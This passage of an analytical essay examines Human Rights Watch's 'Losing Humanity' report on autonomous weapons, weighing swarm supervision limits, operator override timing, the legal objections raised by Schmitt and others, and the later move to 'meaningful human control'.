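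Hisham Awad, who led a programme on future military vehicles at BAE Systems, worried about overloading the operator. He explained that the operator of a single vehicle sees the view from that vehicle, but with several vehicles the designers have to select what to display. He thought the critical thing was the interface, which engineers can improve.

Nick Jennings, a control systems specialist at the University of Southampton, was more comfortable with armed swarms. He did not want drones to select targets, but he thought it acceptable for them to decide among themselves which would fire if a human identified the target and gave the order.

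None of the three mentions dozens or hundreds of aircraft. The article supports a general worry about overload, but only one expert in it makes a much stronger claim, so it doesn't support the phrase "many experts". Human Rights Watch may still be right about large swarms, but it needed better evidence.

### How many robots can one person manage?

Sharkey's limit of one robot is too low as a general rule, since it depends on how much help the robot needs. Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate the limit with a number called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person then needs to put it right. Their formula is equivalent to:

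fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for four and a half minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to nine others, so she can manage ten in all. A car's neglect time is almost zero, so one person can't drive two at once.

One can also run the formula backwards to find how long each drone in a larger swarm has to manage alone:

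| Drones per operator | Time alone, if each intervention takes 30 seconds | Time alone, if each takes a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50 | 24.5 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 100 | 49.5 minutes | 99 minutes |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic for big swarms. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides an operator's intervention into deciding which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows.

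Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high, because real users stepped in earlier when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to get round an obstacle. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues propose a model that they report is more accurate than earlier ones. According to the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), the older models are too optimistic, partly because they do not separate what a robot can do from how its user behaves.

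A more basic problem with applying fan-out to weapons is that it estimates how many robots a person can keep working, and a robot that is attacking the wrong people may still count as working well. Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, so one way to raise fan-out is to build drones that need very little attention. The Harpy needs no input from its crew after launch, so on paper one crew could manage any number of Harpys without supervising any of them.

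How many attacks an operator can supervise depends on the time between targets. The earlier limit of 20 aircraft per operator assumed that targets appear at even intervals, but a swarm meant to overwhelm an air defence system has to arrive all at once. If 50 drones each pick a target in the same minute and each check takes 30 seconds, the operator can check only two in that minute. Checking all 50 would take one operator 25 minutes, or 25 operators one minute, assuming that time pressure and automation bias do not make the checks worse.

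### A hundred robots in a mock town

Elektor's *If you think one drone with rockets is scary…* (2015) describes how the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 drones in two swarms of 25, with one operator for each swarm. The drones exchanged information by radio and followed leaders. The flight demonstrated coordinated flying but did not show how well the operators understood what each drone was doing.

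The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, later measured the strain on the operator in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. According to The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, the programme aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of 250 or more air and ground robots in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

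The evidence comes from the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell that the US Army uses for training. Two swarm commanders worked separate shifts, each in sole charge of the swarm. The commander saw the town only as a model in a virtual reality headset, which also showed the robots and whatever they had found. The swarm could combine real vehicles with simulated ones, and the commander directed both in the same way. Sensors recorded measures such as heart rate and posture, and software used the readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds.

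The software made an estimate every five seconds and classed 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates as overload, or about 32 minutes out of nearly 17 hours. Adams told Mobility Engineering, in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, that the commanders often crossed the threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions.

The result surprised people in the field because, as Adams explained to IEEE Spectrum, older theories and some of her own early work had suggested that one person could manage only a limited number of robots. But it comes from two people, both of whom had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. An exhausted infantryman with a week's training might do much worse. The software had been trained on a different task to recognise overload, and it used a model's estimate of the commanders'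 visual workload instead of measuring it. That gap matters because checking targets is mostly visual work.

The commanders coped because they assigned jobs instead of directing each robot. Adams compared their orders to a sports team's plays, according to the Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024). A commander might point at a building and order a survey. A program then picked nearby drones with suitable cameras, the drones planned their own routes, and fresh ones could replace those with low batteries. The commander's workload depended largely on how many jobs she assigned, and one job could occupy a dozen drones. The simple fan-out formula does not describe this arrangement, because it assumes that a person attends to one robot at a time.

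### Steering and judging

Steering the swarm at Fort Campbell involved almost no judgment about whom to attack. DARPA had marked enemies, civilians, explosives and other objects with printed square codes that a drone's camera could read easily. The software looked up each code in a table to find out what the object was and whether it was hostile. The drones did not have to tell a rocket launcher from irrigation pipes, so the commander did not have to notice such mistakes.

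Suppose the army replaced the codes with real people and vehicles, and each of 100 robots found one possible target an hour. If the commander took 30 seconds to check each one, she would spend 50 minutes of every hour looking at pictures, leaving ten for everything else. She might still move the swarm around the town competently but have little time to study any picture that looked odd.

The operator would also need a connection to the robots. The OFFSET vehicles sometimes lost contact with their base station when buildings got in the way. An override is useless during those gaps unless the robot holds its fire until the connection returns. Armies have an incentive to build robots that carry on instead. DARPA said that in another of its projects a group of drones over Arizona had adapted to unexpected threats after losing human communication, and the BBC's *How swarming drones will change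 warfare* asks whether that made the group an autonomous weapon. By Human Rights Watch's definitions, the drones are out of the loop while they are cut off if they may select and attack targets, but not if they may only fly and search.

Singer, who wrote *Wired for War*, made a more general argument to the Los Angeles Times in *Swarming attack drones could soon be real weapons for the military* (2019). "The swarm idea inherently drives you toward autonomy", he said, because the drones have to work together and share information. He is right about coordination, which is too fast and complicated for a person to direct by hand. But drones can arrange their own formation without choosing their own targets, just as an aircraft can land itself without doing so.

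### One order for many drones

Defenders of swarms can reply that Human Rights Watch is wrong to judge human control by the operator's role in each individual attack. A general does not approve every rifle shot, and the operator of a swarm might likewise control it well enough by deciding where, when and against what it may attack.

In Jennings's version, a human chooses each particular target and the drones decide which of them will strike it. If 50 drones attack one radar, the operator has one decision, and she can spend ten minutes on it. A British trial worked roughly this way. The Engineer's *Autonomy at Qinetiq* describes an operator who directed a group of simulated drones in broad terms and carried out a simulated attack on a moving target. FlightGlobal, reporting on a swarm trial run from a Tornado fighter, quotes a claim that managing the drones was no harder than operating a targeting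 pod, which is believable when there is one target.

Drones have since worked this way in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. People set the target, and the drones, usually about three, worked out when each should strike. New Scientist reported an Israeli swarm over Gaza in 2021, but too little is public about its operators to classify it.

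The wording in "Losing Humanity" allows Jennings's version, because deciding which drone will fire is not selecting a target. The size of a swarm therefore cannot by itself make it a fully autonomous weapon, and an operator may supervise a hundred drones with one target better than ten drones with ten targets.

In the second version, the operator names only an area, a period and a type of target, such as any air defence radar in a certain valley within the next hour, and vets no individual attack. Human Rights Watch's definitions do not clearly settle this case. An on-the-loop weapon needs an operator who "can override the robots' actions", which might mean each action or only the operation as a whole. The ban on page 46 concerns weapons with very limited human involvement but does not specify that the involvement must come at the moment of attack.

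The passage on SWARMS suggests that Human Rights Watch would have rejected the second version. The operator of that swarm was to direct it as a group, so if directing the group were sufficient control, there would have been no reason to call the swarm de facto out of the loop. But "Losing Humanity" also counts the Harpy among weapons over which humans still retain control, though its crew sets little more than an area and a type of radar. Fifty Harpys that cannot be recalled would then be under human control, while fifty similar aircraft that an operator could recall might not be. That cannot be right, because the aircraft that can be recalled have the better claim to be under human control. Either both groups are under sufficient control or neither is.

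Whether such limits protect anyone depends on the target and the place, as it did with a single Harpy. A swarm adds the danger that one drone's mistake about irrigation pipes could bring ten others to the same farm, if the drones share what they find. Sharing can also correct mistakes, since a second drone may see the pipes from a better angle, but only if the software treats the first report as unconfirmed.

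An order to stop the whole swarm can protect many people even if the operator has not vetted a single shot. If the 50 drones attack 12 seconds apart, the first hits a farm, and the operator needs 30 seconds to understand what has happened and stop the swarm, only three drones will have struck. If all 50 dive within the same ten seconds, her order comes too late to stop any of them. A regulator could therefore ask about the time between attacks, which engineers can set in the software, as well as the number of drones per operator.

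OFFSET's mission plans contain another safeguard. The team divided them into phases, and the later phases could wait for a signal from the commander. Usually the swarm first gathered information, then located the main target and finally moved in to secure it. An armed swarm could work the same way, searching a valley by itself and then waiting while the operator reviewed what it had found. Twelve possible targets at 30 seconds each would take her six minutes, and no drone would attack anything she had not approved. But in that time, a rocket launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel four kilometres.

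## How the categories shaped the call for a ban

A pause for review would let armies keep armed swarms on certain conditions, but Human Rights Watch wanted a prohibition. Pages 46 to 48 of "Losing Humanity" set out three recommendations to states and one to the people who build robots:

1. States should agree on a binding treaty that prohibits the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.
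2. Each state should prohibit the same three activities in its own laws and policies.
3. States should review any technology that could lead to fully autonomous weapons, from the very beginning of development until the end of testing.
4. Roboticists should adopt a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons, so that they consider the legal and ethical problems at every stage.

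The proposed treaty would ban robotic weapons that can choose to use lethal force without human input or supervision, and those with "such limited human involvement" in targeting decisions that humans are effectively out of the loop. Human Rights Watch admits on page 46 that finding the line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy will take further study. It therefore called for the ban before it knew exactly which weapons the ban should cover.

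The laws of war mainly govern how armies use weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), which answers twelve objections to the ban, argues that a treaty could also stop anyone from developing or making fully autonomous weapons, which would keep them away from governments and armed groups that ignore the laws of war. The proposed ban covers development, production and use, but not transfer or stockpiling, both of which the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits for cluster munitions. This omission matters little unless somebody owns a fully autonomous weapon.

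### What the sorting did for the campaign

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies why only some causes attract global campaigns, wrote about the report for Duck of Minerva on the day it came out. She thought it had "significantly honed" how campaigners presented the issue. Until then, people had confused autonomous weapons with drones, and opponents had used a jumble of arguments, from the robots' poor judgment to the fear that they would make wars more likely. "Losing Humanity" separated the three loop categories and focused on protecting civilians, which Carpenter considered the theme most likely to interest humanitarian lawyers and armed forces.

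The categories explain only part of the report's influence. In earlier research, Carpenter found that the best predictor of a weapons campaign's prominence was whether Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross had joined it, so a report with the same definitions from a small group might have gone unnoticed.

"Losing Humanity" classed remotely piloted drones as in-the-loop weapons, which kept them out of the proposed ban. The United States could have signed a treaty based on it and kept its Predators. Human Rights Watch could also offer drones as an alternative to autonomous weapons. When critics argued that robots would save soldiers' lives, it could reply that armed drones already did so while a human made the final decision to fire.

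Calling missile defences automatic removed another group of likely opponents. "Losing Humanity" came out while Israel was using Iron Dome against rockets from Gaza, and a campaign to protect civilians would have struggled to explain why Israel should switch it off. But not every lawyer accepted the label. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, classes Iron Dome, Aegis and the Patriot as human-supervised autonomous systems. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, calls the Phalanx an autonomous weapon long used for defence. If they are right, the exemption has to rest on what these weapons shoot at and where.

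The weapons left for the ban to cover did not exist yet, according to Human Rights Watch. Steve Goose of its Arms Division explained in the press release why this was an advantage: the more countries invest in a technology, the harder it is to persuade them to give it up. No country would have to scrap weapons it already had, unless the Harpy counted as one of the banned weapons.

The limited-supervision rule stopped a government from exempting a weapon by assigning someone to watch a screen. It was also the part that summaries conveyed least accurately. The press release describes the weapons as able to fire "without human intervention" and leaves the rule out. The news agency report by Smith (2012), *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges*, describes robots that shoot people "without permission from their human handlers". Read literally, Smith's wording covers every on-the-loop weapon,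 even one with a ten-minute countdown, because an operator who can only override an attack never gives permission for it. The press release's wording could exclude even an aircraft with a half-second override, because a human is able to intervene. The two descriptions, both published the day the report appeared, therefore differed on whether on-the-loop weapons were included.

A reader of Carpenter's post raised the same problem in the comments, agreeing that human control was essential but finding it unclear "at what level that control needs to be exerted". He also objected to the emphasis on civilians. He wrote that claims about what machines cannot do would draw the campaign into a debate about the limits of artificial intelligence and result in codes of ethics and cautious deployment. He preferred to base the case on a right not to be killed by a machine's decision, and he also wanted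 restrictions on drones.

Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners pick the part of a case most likely to persuade their audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate ties it to human rights and humanitarian law. Her reply explains the organization's choice of argument but doesn't show that it was sound. That choice also explains why supervision matters so much in "Losing Humanity", since a supervisor with enough time makes a real difference to protecting civilians. It is less obvious that a chance to override the machine is a remedy if the wrong lies in letting it choose whom to kill.

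### Three arguments and half a second

"Losing Humanity" gives three main reasons for the ban: robots could not obey the laws of war, they would lack the feelings that restrain soldiers, and nobody could fairly be held accountable for their unlawful killings. These reasons apply most easily to a robot with no supervisor. But the proposed ban also covers the aircraft above the road when its operator has half a second to stop an attack, so each reason should apply in that case too.

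The first reason for a ban applies even to a supervised weapon if its operator has too little time to assess an attack. The software then has to judge both the target and the likely harm to civilians, just as it would with no operator. An operator with ten minutes could make both judgments herself, so this reason supports drawing the line according to how well a person can supervise the weapon.

The argument about human restraint applies differently to in-the-loop and on-the-loop weapons. Human Rights Watch cites S. L. A. Marshall, an American general who interviewed soldiers in the Second World War and reported that only 15 to 20% of them usually fired at the enemy. He attributed this to a reluctance to kill rather than to cowardice. Historians have disputed his figures, but if he was even partly right, many soldiers spared people by doing nothing. The operator of an in-the-loop weapon can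 do the same by withholding her command, but an on-the-loop weapon attacks unless she intervenes, so her reluctance alone does not prevent the attack.

"Losing Humanity" warns that a dictator could use robots against crowds without worrying that his troops would refuse to fire. If the robots were in-the-loop drones, he would still need operators willing to order each attack. On-the-loop drones attack unless an operator stops them, so he would need only operators who do nothing, which is easier for frightened people even when they have ten minutes to intervene. The argument therefore also counts against some well-supervised weapons that the ban would allow.

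Schmitt replies that emotions also cause atrocities, citing Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. This is a fair objection to relying on compassion, and it points to one advantage of an on-the-loop weapon, which is that an operator who can only override attacks can stop one out of mercy but cannot start one out of rage. She needs time to see the victim, though, and if she has only half a second, she can neither show mercy nor influence the software's choice.

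Human Rights Watch argues that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable if a robot unexpectedly attacked civilians. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crimes only if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them, but he could neither foresee this attack nor punish a machine. The programmer may not have foreseen it either. American law generally protects defence contractors from lawsuits over their products, and few victims of war can afford to sue. Schmitt and Thurnher, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, answer that somebody still decides "how to program the system and when to launch it". Human Rights Watch accepts that this person is responsible if the robot was plainly unsuited to its surroundings, so the dispute is about accidents that nobody could reasonably have predicted.

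An on-the-loop weapon adds another possible defendant, the operator. A court would know who she was and that she did not press the override button. But convicting someone of a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and she had no time to form an intention or learn what the target was. The gap in accountability therefore remains, although the army can now easily blame her. Human Rights Watch could have used this argument to support its limited-supervision rule, but its chapter on accountability instead uses definitions to avoid the problem.

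### The conflict on page 44

On page 2, "Losing Humanity" counts on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous if their human supervision is too limited. On page 44, it states that fully autonomous weapons operate "by definition, free of human supervision". The operator with half a second does supervise the aircraft, however badly, so the aircraft is fully autonomous under the page 2 definition but not under the page 44 one.

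The most charitable explanation is that the sentence on page 44 means effective supervision and the conflict is a slip of wording, as the scope on page 46 suggests. But a manufacturer that wanted to sell the half-second aircraft could quote page 44 to argue that any weapon with a supervisor falls outside the class. That would reopen the loophole that page 2 was written to close.

The definition on page 44 also narrows the case for the ban. If every weapon in the class lacks a supervisor, the chapter on accountability does not need to address whether a supervisor who had half a second to intervene could fairly be blamed. The case for banning badly supervised weapons then depends on the other two arguments. A treaty drafter could fix the definition by adding "effective" before "human supervision", but would then have to decide what makes supervision effective.

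### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

In a reply published in February 2013, Schmitt accuses Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A biological weapon is unlawful even against enemy soldiers, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that can be used unlawfully, for example to shoot a civilian. His closest example is the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Firing Scuds at cities was unlawful because they could not reliably hit the military targets there. But Iraq could have used them lawfully against troops in open desert, so the missile itself was lawful.

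Schmitt draws the same conclusion about robots. A military could lawfully use even a robot that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian to attack tanks in a remote desert, or from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes, as long as its operators could confine it to that area. Using it on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic could be unlawful, he says. He also concedes that a robot built to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not distinguish civilians. Schmitt and Human Rights Watch are therefore closer on the aircraft above the road than his description of the report as largely "counter-factual or counter-normative" suggests.

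Schmitt is right about the existing law, and "Losing Humanity" is wrong if it means that every use of such a weapon would be illegal. This does not refute the call for a ban, because a treaty makes new law and can prohibit a weapon that has some lawful uses. Human Rights Watch points out that supporters of cluster munitions also defended them by describing an attack on a military target in an empty desert. But armies used them widely in populated areas, and 107 states adopted a convention against them in 2008.

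The comparison with cluster munitions shows that a weapon can be banned even if it has a few lawful uses. It is less persuasive about how much harm robots would do, because the harm from cluster munitions was known from decades of casualties, while the harm from robots was largely predicted. Engineers could also program a robot to shut down when it leaves a permitted area, which they cannot do with a cluster bomb after its release. Human Rights Watch answers that a repressive government or an armed group could change the programming, just as the buyer of a sentry gun might change its mode.

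Schmitt also objects that if the weapons cannot meet the legal standards, they are already unlawful and need no ban. Human Rights Watch replies that a treaty would avoid a separate argument about each weapon and make the law clear to states that carry out no legal reviews. This is a considerable practical benefit, since many governments lack the lawyers or engineers to examine a robot's software.

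### Does lawful use need an override?

No general rule of the laws of war requires a weapon to have an override. Schmitt and Thurnher repeat Thurnher's earlier point that humans can make the necessary judgments when they program and launch the robot. In his own article, Schmitt describes how this might work for proportionality. A commander would set a conservative limit on the civilian harm the robot may cause when attacking a tank. The software could raise the limit if it found several tanks together, since they pose a greater threat, or adjust it according to whether the tank was driving towards or away from the front.

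Human Rights Watch replies that deciding to send a robot is different from deciding to attack. Suppose a commander sets the limit at two civilian deaths per tank in the morning, and the enemy army collapses at noon. Destroying another tank then brings little military advantage, so two deaths may be excessive, but the robot still applies the morning's limit. Schmitt accepts that military advantage changes in this way and that operators must be able to adjust the limits, but an operator who can no longer reach the robot cannot do so.

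Schmitt's account of another rule supports overrides more than he acknowledges. The laws of war require an attacker to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. "Losing Humanity" hardly discusses this rule, as Schmitt complains. On his reading, an army may not use a robot on its own if another militarily feasible means of identifying targets would measurably improve its accuracy. His example of such a means is a drone that first locates the enemy more precisely.

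A human supervisor can be such a means. If an operator with a clear picture and two minutes to decide would catch mistakes that the software misses, and the delay would do little harm, the rule on Schmitt's own reading seems to require the army to use her. It would not require this if the delay meant letting a shell hit a barracks. So lawful use needs a real chance to override in some attacks but not in others. A general ban on weapons that lack that chance would go further than this rule, which is one reason Human Rights Watch needs a treaty.

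### Robots that spare civilians

Schmitt's main argument against the ban also rests on the precautions rule. If several weapons can achieve the same military result, an attacker must choose the one likely to cause the least civilian harm. Suppose a human-controlled strike would probably kill six civilians and a robot would probably kill two. If the robot is available and equally effective, the attacker must use it. If a treaty has banned the robot and six deaths would not be excessive, the attacker may use the human-controlled weapon, which would probably kill four more civilians.

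Others made this objection within weeks of the report's release. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security blog Lawfare, asked in the title of a post whether Human Rights Watch preferred "disproportionate and indiscriminate humans to discriminating and proportionate robots". Tom Malinowski, then the organisation's Washington director, defended its position on the same site. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, American law professors who had posted their own critique there, argued that better targeting software might misidentify fewer people and let armies use less force.

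Human Rights Watch replies that some armies would ignore the precautions rule and use the robots anyway. This is only a partial answer, because an army that ignores one rule may ignore a ban too. But it is easier to misuse a weapon already in the arsenal than to develop and build a prohibited one in secret.

A better reply is to ask why the robot would kill fewer people. Engineers can also give an in-the-loop weapon a smaller warhead, or the non-lethal weapons and more precise sensors that Schmitt mentions as possible advantages of a robot. Removing the human operator helps civilians only if the software decides better alone than the operator does with its advice, or if the operator cannot decide in time. The first is possible because people make mistakes. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi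 helicopters and shot them down.

Human Rights Watch thinks machines are unlikely ever to make better decisions than humans, and the 2014 paper predicts that they would probably never comply reliably with distinction and proportionality. *Beyond the Ban* calls scholars who are certain of this "techno-pessimists". A ban that depends on such a forecast loses much of its support if the forecast proves wrong. Human Rights Watch therefore also argues on moral grounds that machines should not have power over life and death, even if they would use it better. It quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, who wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality".

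That argument does not depend on the progress of software, but it fits the report's categories poorly. An on-the-loop weapon also selects its own targets, and a good override only lets someone reject the selection. Arguably, an operator who studies the target for ten minutes and lets the attack proceed has made the choice her own, unlike an operator who has half a second. Whether her silence is enough is a moral question that the time available cannot settle. The wider dispute continues. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answered his critics at the end of a symposium on his earlier article and doubted that they would ever agree about the weapons' potential.

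### Too early or too vague?

Schmitt calls the proposed ban premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. This is less convincing for on-the-loop weapons, because he classifies the Patriot and Aegis as human-supervised autonomous systems. These systems had been in service for many years and had already shot down friendly aircraft and an airliner. His point applies only to out-of-the-loop weapons, and even there the Harpy is an exception.

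Anderson and Waxman, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, object that research on machine decisions was only a couple of decades old and that states should not rule out good results in advance. Human Rights Watch replies with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. While admitting that nobody can prove a technical solution impossible, it adds that nobody can prove one will work.

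The principle does not settle whether to ban these weapons, because a ban could also do harm by keeping a more accurate weapon from an army that would have used it carefully. But banning a useful weapon too early would be easier to correct than waiting too long, since states could amend the treaty rather than having to persuade dozens of armies to disarm. The case for an early ban is therefore stronger for weapons that attack people, where a mistake would do the most harm, than for a weapon that attacks only radars at sea.

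Vagueness is a more serious problem for the ban than timing. Human Rights Watch prefers a ban to regulation because regulators would have to judge each use separately and would argue over terms such as "populated area". But the ban also covers on-the-loop weapons with limited supervision, which invites the same kind of argument over how much supervision is enough. Although the ban is simple to apply to a robot with no supervisor, applying it to on-the-loop weapons would require much the same case-by-case judgment that Human Rights Watch rejects in regulation.

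According to Schmitt, the Pentagon's directive of November 2012 instead allowed human-supervised weapons to select targets only when defending bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and never to select humans as targets. Senior officials could approve exceptions. A C-RAM gun that fires at mortar shells meets this standard, while an on-the-loop aircraft that hunts rocket crews above a road needs special approval, however much time its operator has. This rule is clearer because an official can check what a weapon targets much more easily than whether its operator is overworked. But as US policy it binds no other country, and it lets the department that wants the weapons approve the exceptions.

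Other critics preferred to explain the existing law. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict*, noted that many of the problems would arise at an uncertain point in the future. According to the Heritage Foundation's *A Manual Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, they chose a manual over a treaty, hoping that governments and independent experts would reach broad agreement while writing it. The foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the United States to lead that work.

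A manual could usefully spell out when the duty to take precautions calls for a human supervisor, but it cannot create a duty that the law lacks. Human Rights Watch also doubts that non-binding standards would restrain a government at war, or that governments would be open enough about secret weapons for shared standards to develop. Anderson and Waxman, in turn, consider a ban unrealistic because armed forces rarely give up useful technology. Human Rights Watch answers that sceptics said the same about landmines and cluster munitions, and that a treaty creates a stigma that affects even states that have not joined it. By the end of 2016, the list of objections it answered had grown to sixteen (Human Rights Watch, 2016).

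### The precedent of blinding lasers

Campaigners can cite blinding lasers as a precedent, because states banned them before any army had deployed them. In October 1995, states added the ban as a protocol to the CCW, the convention on conventional weapons under which they later discussed autonomous ones. The protocol, which took effect in July 1998, prohibits states from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their purposes.

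Human Rights Watch also campaigned for the ban on blinding lasers, and traces much of that ban's success to the Martens Clause. Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross held meetings of experts on these lasers. The experts disagreed on whether blinding broke the main rules of the laws of war, but many found it repugnant. One said he could not introduce such a weapon in his country because the public "would be repulsed at the idea". Human Rights Watch sees a similar reaction to autonomous weapons in Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 68% of those with an opinion were opposed.

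Schmitt thinks the clause now matters little, because it applies only where treaties leave a gap and treaties now cover most questions about weapons. Human Rights Watch replies that no treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. Whoever is right, the protocol is a good precedent for acting early and for giving weight to public revulsion when lawyers disagree.

The protocol on blinding lasers is a poor precedent for the scope of the ban. It does not prohibit developing or producing the lasers, two of the three activities that Human Rights Watch wanted to ban. It also identifies them by what they are designed to do to a victim's eyes, whereas autonomy does not determine the injury a weapon causes. As Schmitt observes, the rule against unnecessary suffering concerns a weapon's effect on its target, not how the weapon came to attack. A bullet from a sentry gun makes the same wound whether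 an operator commanded the shot, failed to override it or had no part in it.

Blinding lasers were also easier to give up, because armies had many other ways to injure people. Armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of using them lawfully. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would deny armies the ability to attack when the radio link is jammed or the fighting is too fast for an operator, and no substitute with a human in the loop can fully replace that ability.

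## What Human Rights Watch did with the categories after 2012

Human Rights Watch kept calling for a treaty after 2012, but it gradually stopped defining the weapons by the loop. Its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) still uses all three loop terms and compares them with the Pentagon's. It matches on-the-loop weapons with the "human-supervised" weapons that an operator can stop, as described in the Pentagon's November 2012 directive. It also repeats the rule that a weapon that "technically" has a human on the loop can still count as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited.

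The review does not apply the limited-supervision rule consistently. It approves of the directive's lighter regulation of human-supervised weapons and says that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic "do not envision them falling under the definition" of fully autonomous weapons. Read literally, this exempts every weapon that a human supervises and can stop, including the aircraft above the road with a half-second override, which the rule is meant to bring under the ban.

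Human Rights Watch probably meant to exempt only supervised weapons used within the directive's limits, for local defence and not against people, since the surrounding sentences compare these with the Phalanx and C-RAM. Even this narrower exemption depends on what the weapon shoots at and where, and the review does not address whether the operator has time to stop it.

Later in the review, Human Rights Watch raises the question of time, but only about the Pentagon directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It asks whether one operator managing "a dozen on-the-loop weapon systems" could meet that standard. One person might cope if targets appeared at even intervals, but not if all twelve weapons found one at once. Human Rights Watch doesn't answer the question and admits that "appropriate" is hard to define at this stage. The question makes sense only if some supervised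 weapons have too little supervision, which the exemption does not account for.

In a press release the next day, Human Rights Watch (2013) left the rule out and described the weapons as able to attack "without any human intervention". It also reported that the directive requires a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. Under the 2012 definitions, an in-the-loop weapon uses force only on a human command, but the directive allows some weapons to fire unless an operator stops them. Human Rights Watch was now using the phrase in its everyday sense, to mean that a human is involved somehow.

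### From the loop to meaningful control

The CCW states first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, and Human Rights Watch used three different phrases for the problem within two days. *Shaking the Foundations*, its report on policing and human rights, describes robots that fire "without meaningful human intervention". Its paper answering twelve objections to the ban uses "without meaningful human involvement". In a statement to the delegates, Human Rights Watch (2014) asked for "meaningful human control" of the decisions to target and kill in any individual attack on people.

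The word "meaningful" in the definition replaced the limited-supervision rule. A half-second override does not count as meaningful, so no separate rule is needed to exclude it, and readers no longer have to decide first which category the weapon belongs to.

Human Rights Watch kept using the loop terminology for a time. *Shaking the Foundations* adds that fully autonomous weapons, unlike remotely controlled drones, would have no human "in the loop". Under the 2012 definitions, every on-the-loop weapon would then count as fully autonomous, even one whose operator has ten minutes to stop an attack.

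"Control" is also a looser word than "intervention". A commander who picks the area and the type of target before launch has some control over a weapon that nobody can stop afterwards, and Thurnher thought such limits would often be enough. Human Rights Watch tried to rule out that reading by replying that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. But it did not define meaningful control in its statement to the delegates, and called that task "perfectly suited" to the CCW's experts.

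By 2016, Human Rights Watch had settled on the phrase "meaningful human control". *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, its memorandum to CCW delegates that year, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". The United States and Israel preferred "appropriate human judgment", and Israel said its armed forces already built such judgment into the design, testing and deployment of weapons. Human Rights Watch thought "control" more likely to ensure that a human could "reverse a machine's decision" on a particular attack, so the ability to override a weapon remained part of its concept of control.

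The memorandum also states that humans should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". By this standard, the Harpy lacks meaningful human control because its crew controls the operation but does not choose each radar it attacks. An operator who orders a swarm to attack any air defence radar in a valley also lacks such control, unless she can judge each attack.

To support this standard, Human Rights Watch cites the International Court of Justice. In 1986 the court held that the United States was not responsible for the unlawful acts of Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and supplied, because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which those acts occurred. In 2007 the court explained that a state must have such control over each operation, not just over the group's actions in general. The precedent shows that lawyers can work with a demanding idea of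 control, but it does not quite support requiring control of every attack, since one operation can contain many attacks. For example, a commander who sends 50 drones into one valley for an hour seems to control a specific operation in the court's sense.

A closer precedent is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. It prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after checking who is there. The Claymore, a mine that throws its fragments in one direction, can work either way. Human Rights Watch notes that the treaty does not cover it when it is detonated on command, without a tripwire. A treaty could likewise judge the sentry gun with three settings by the setting in use.

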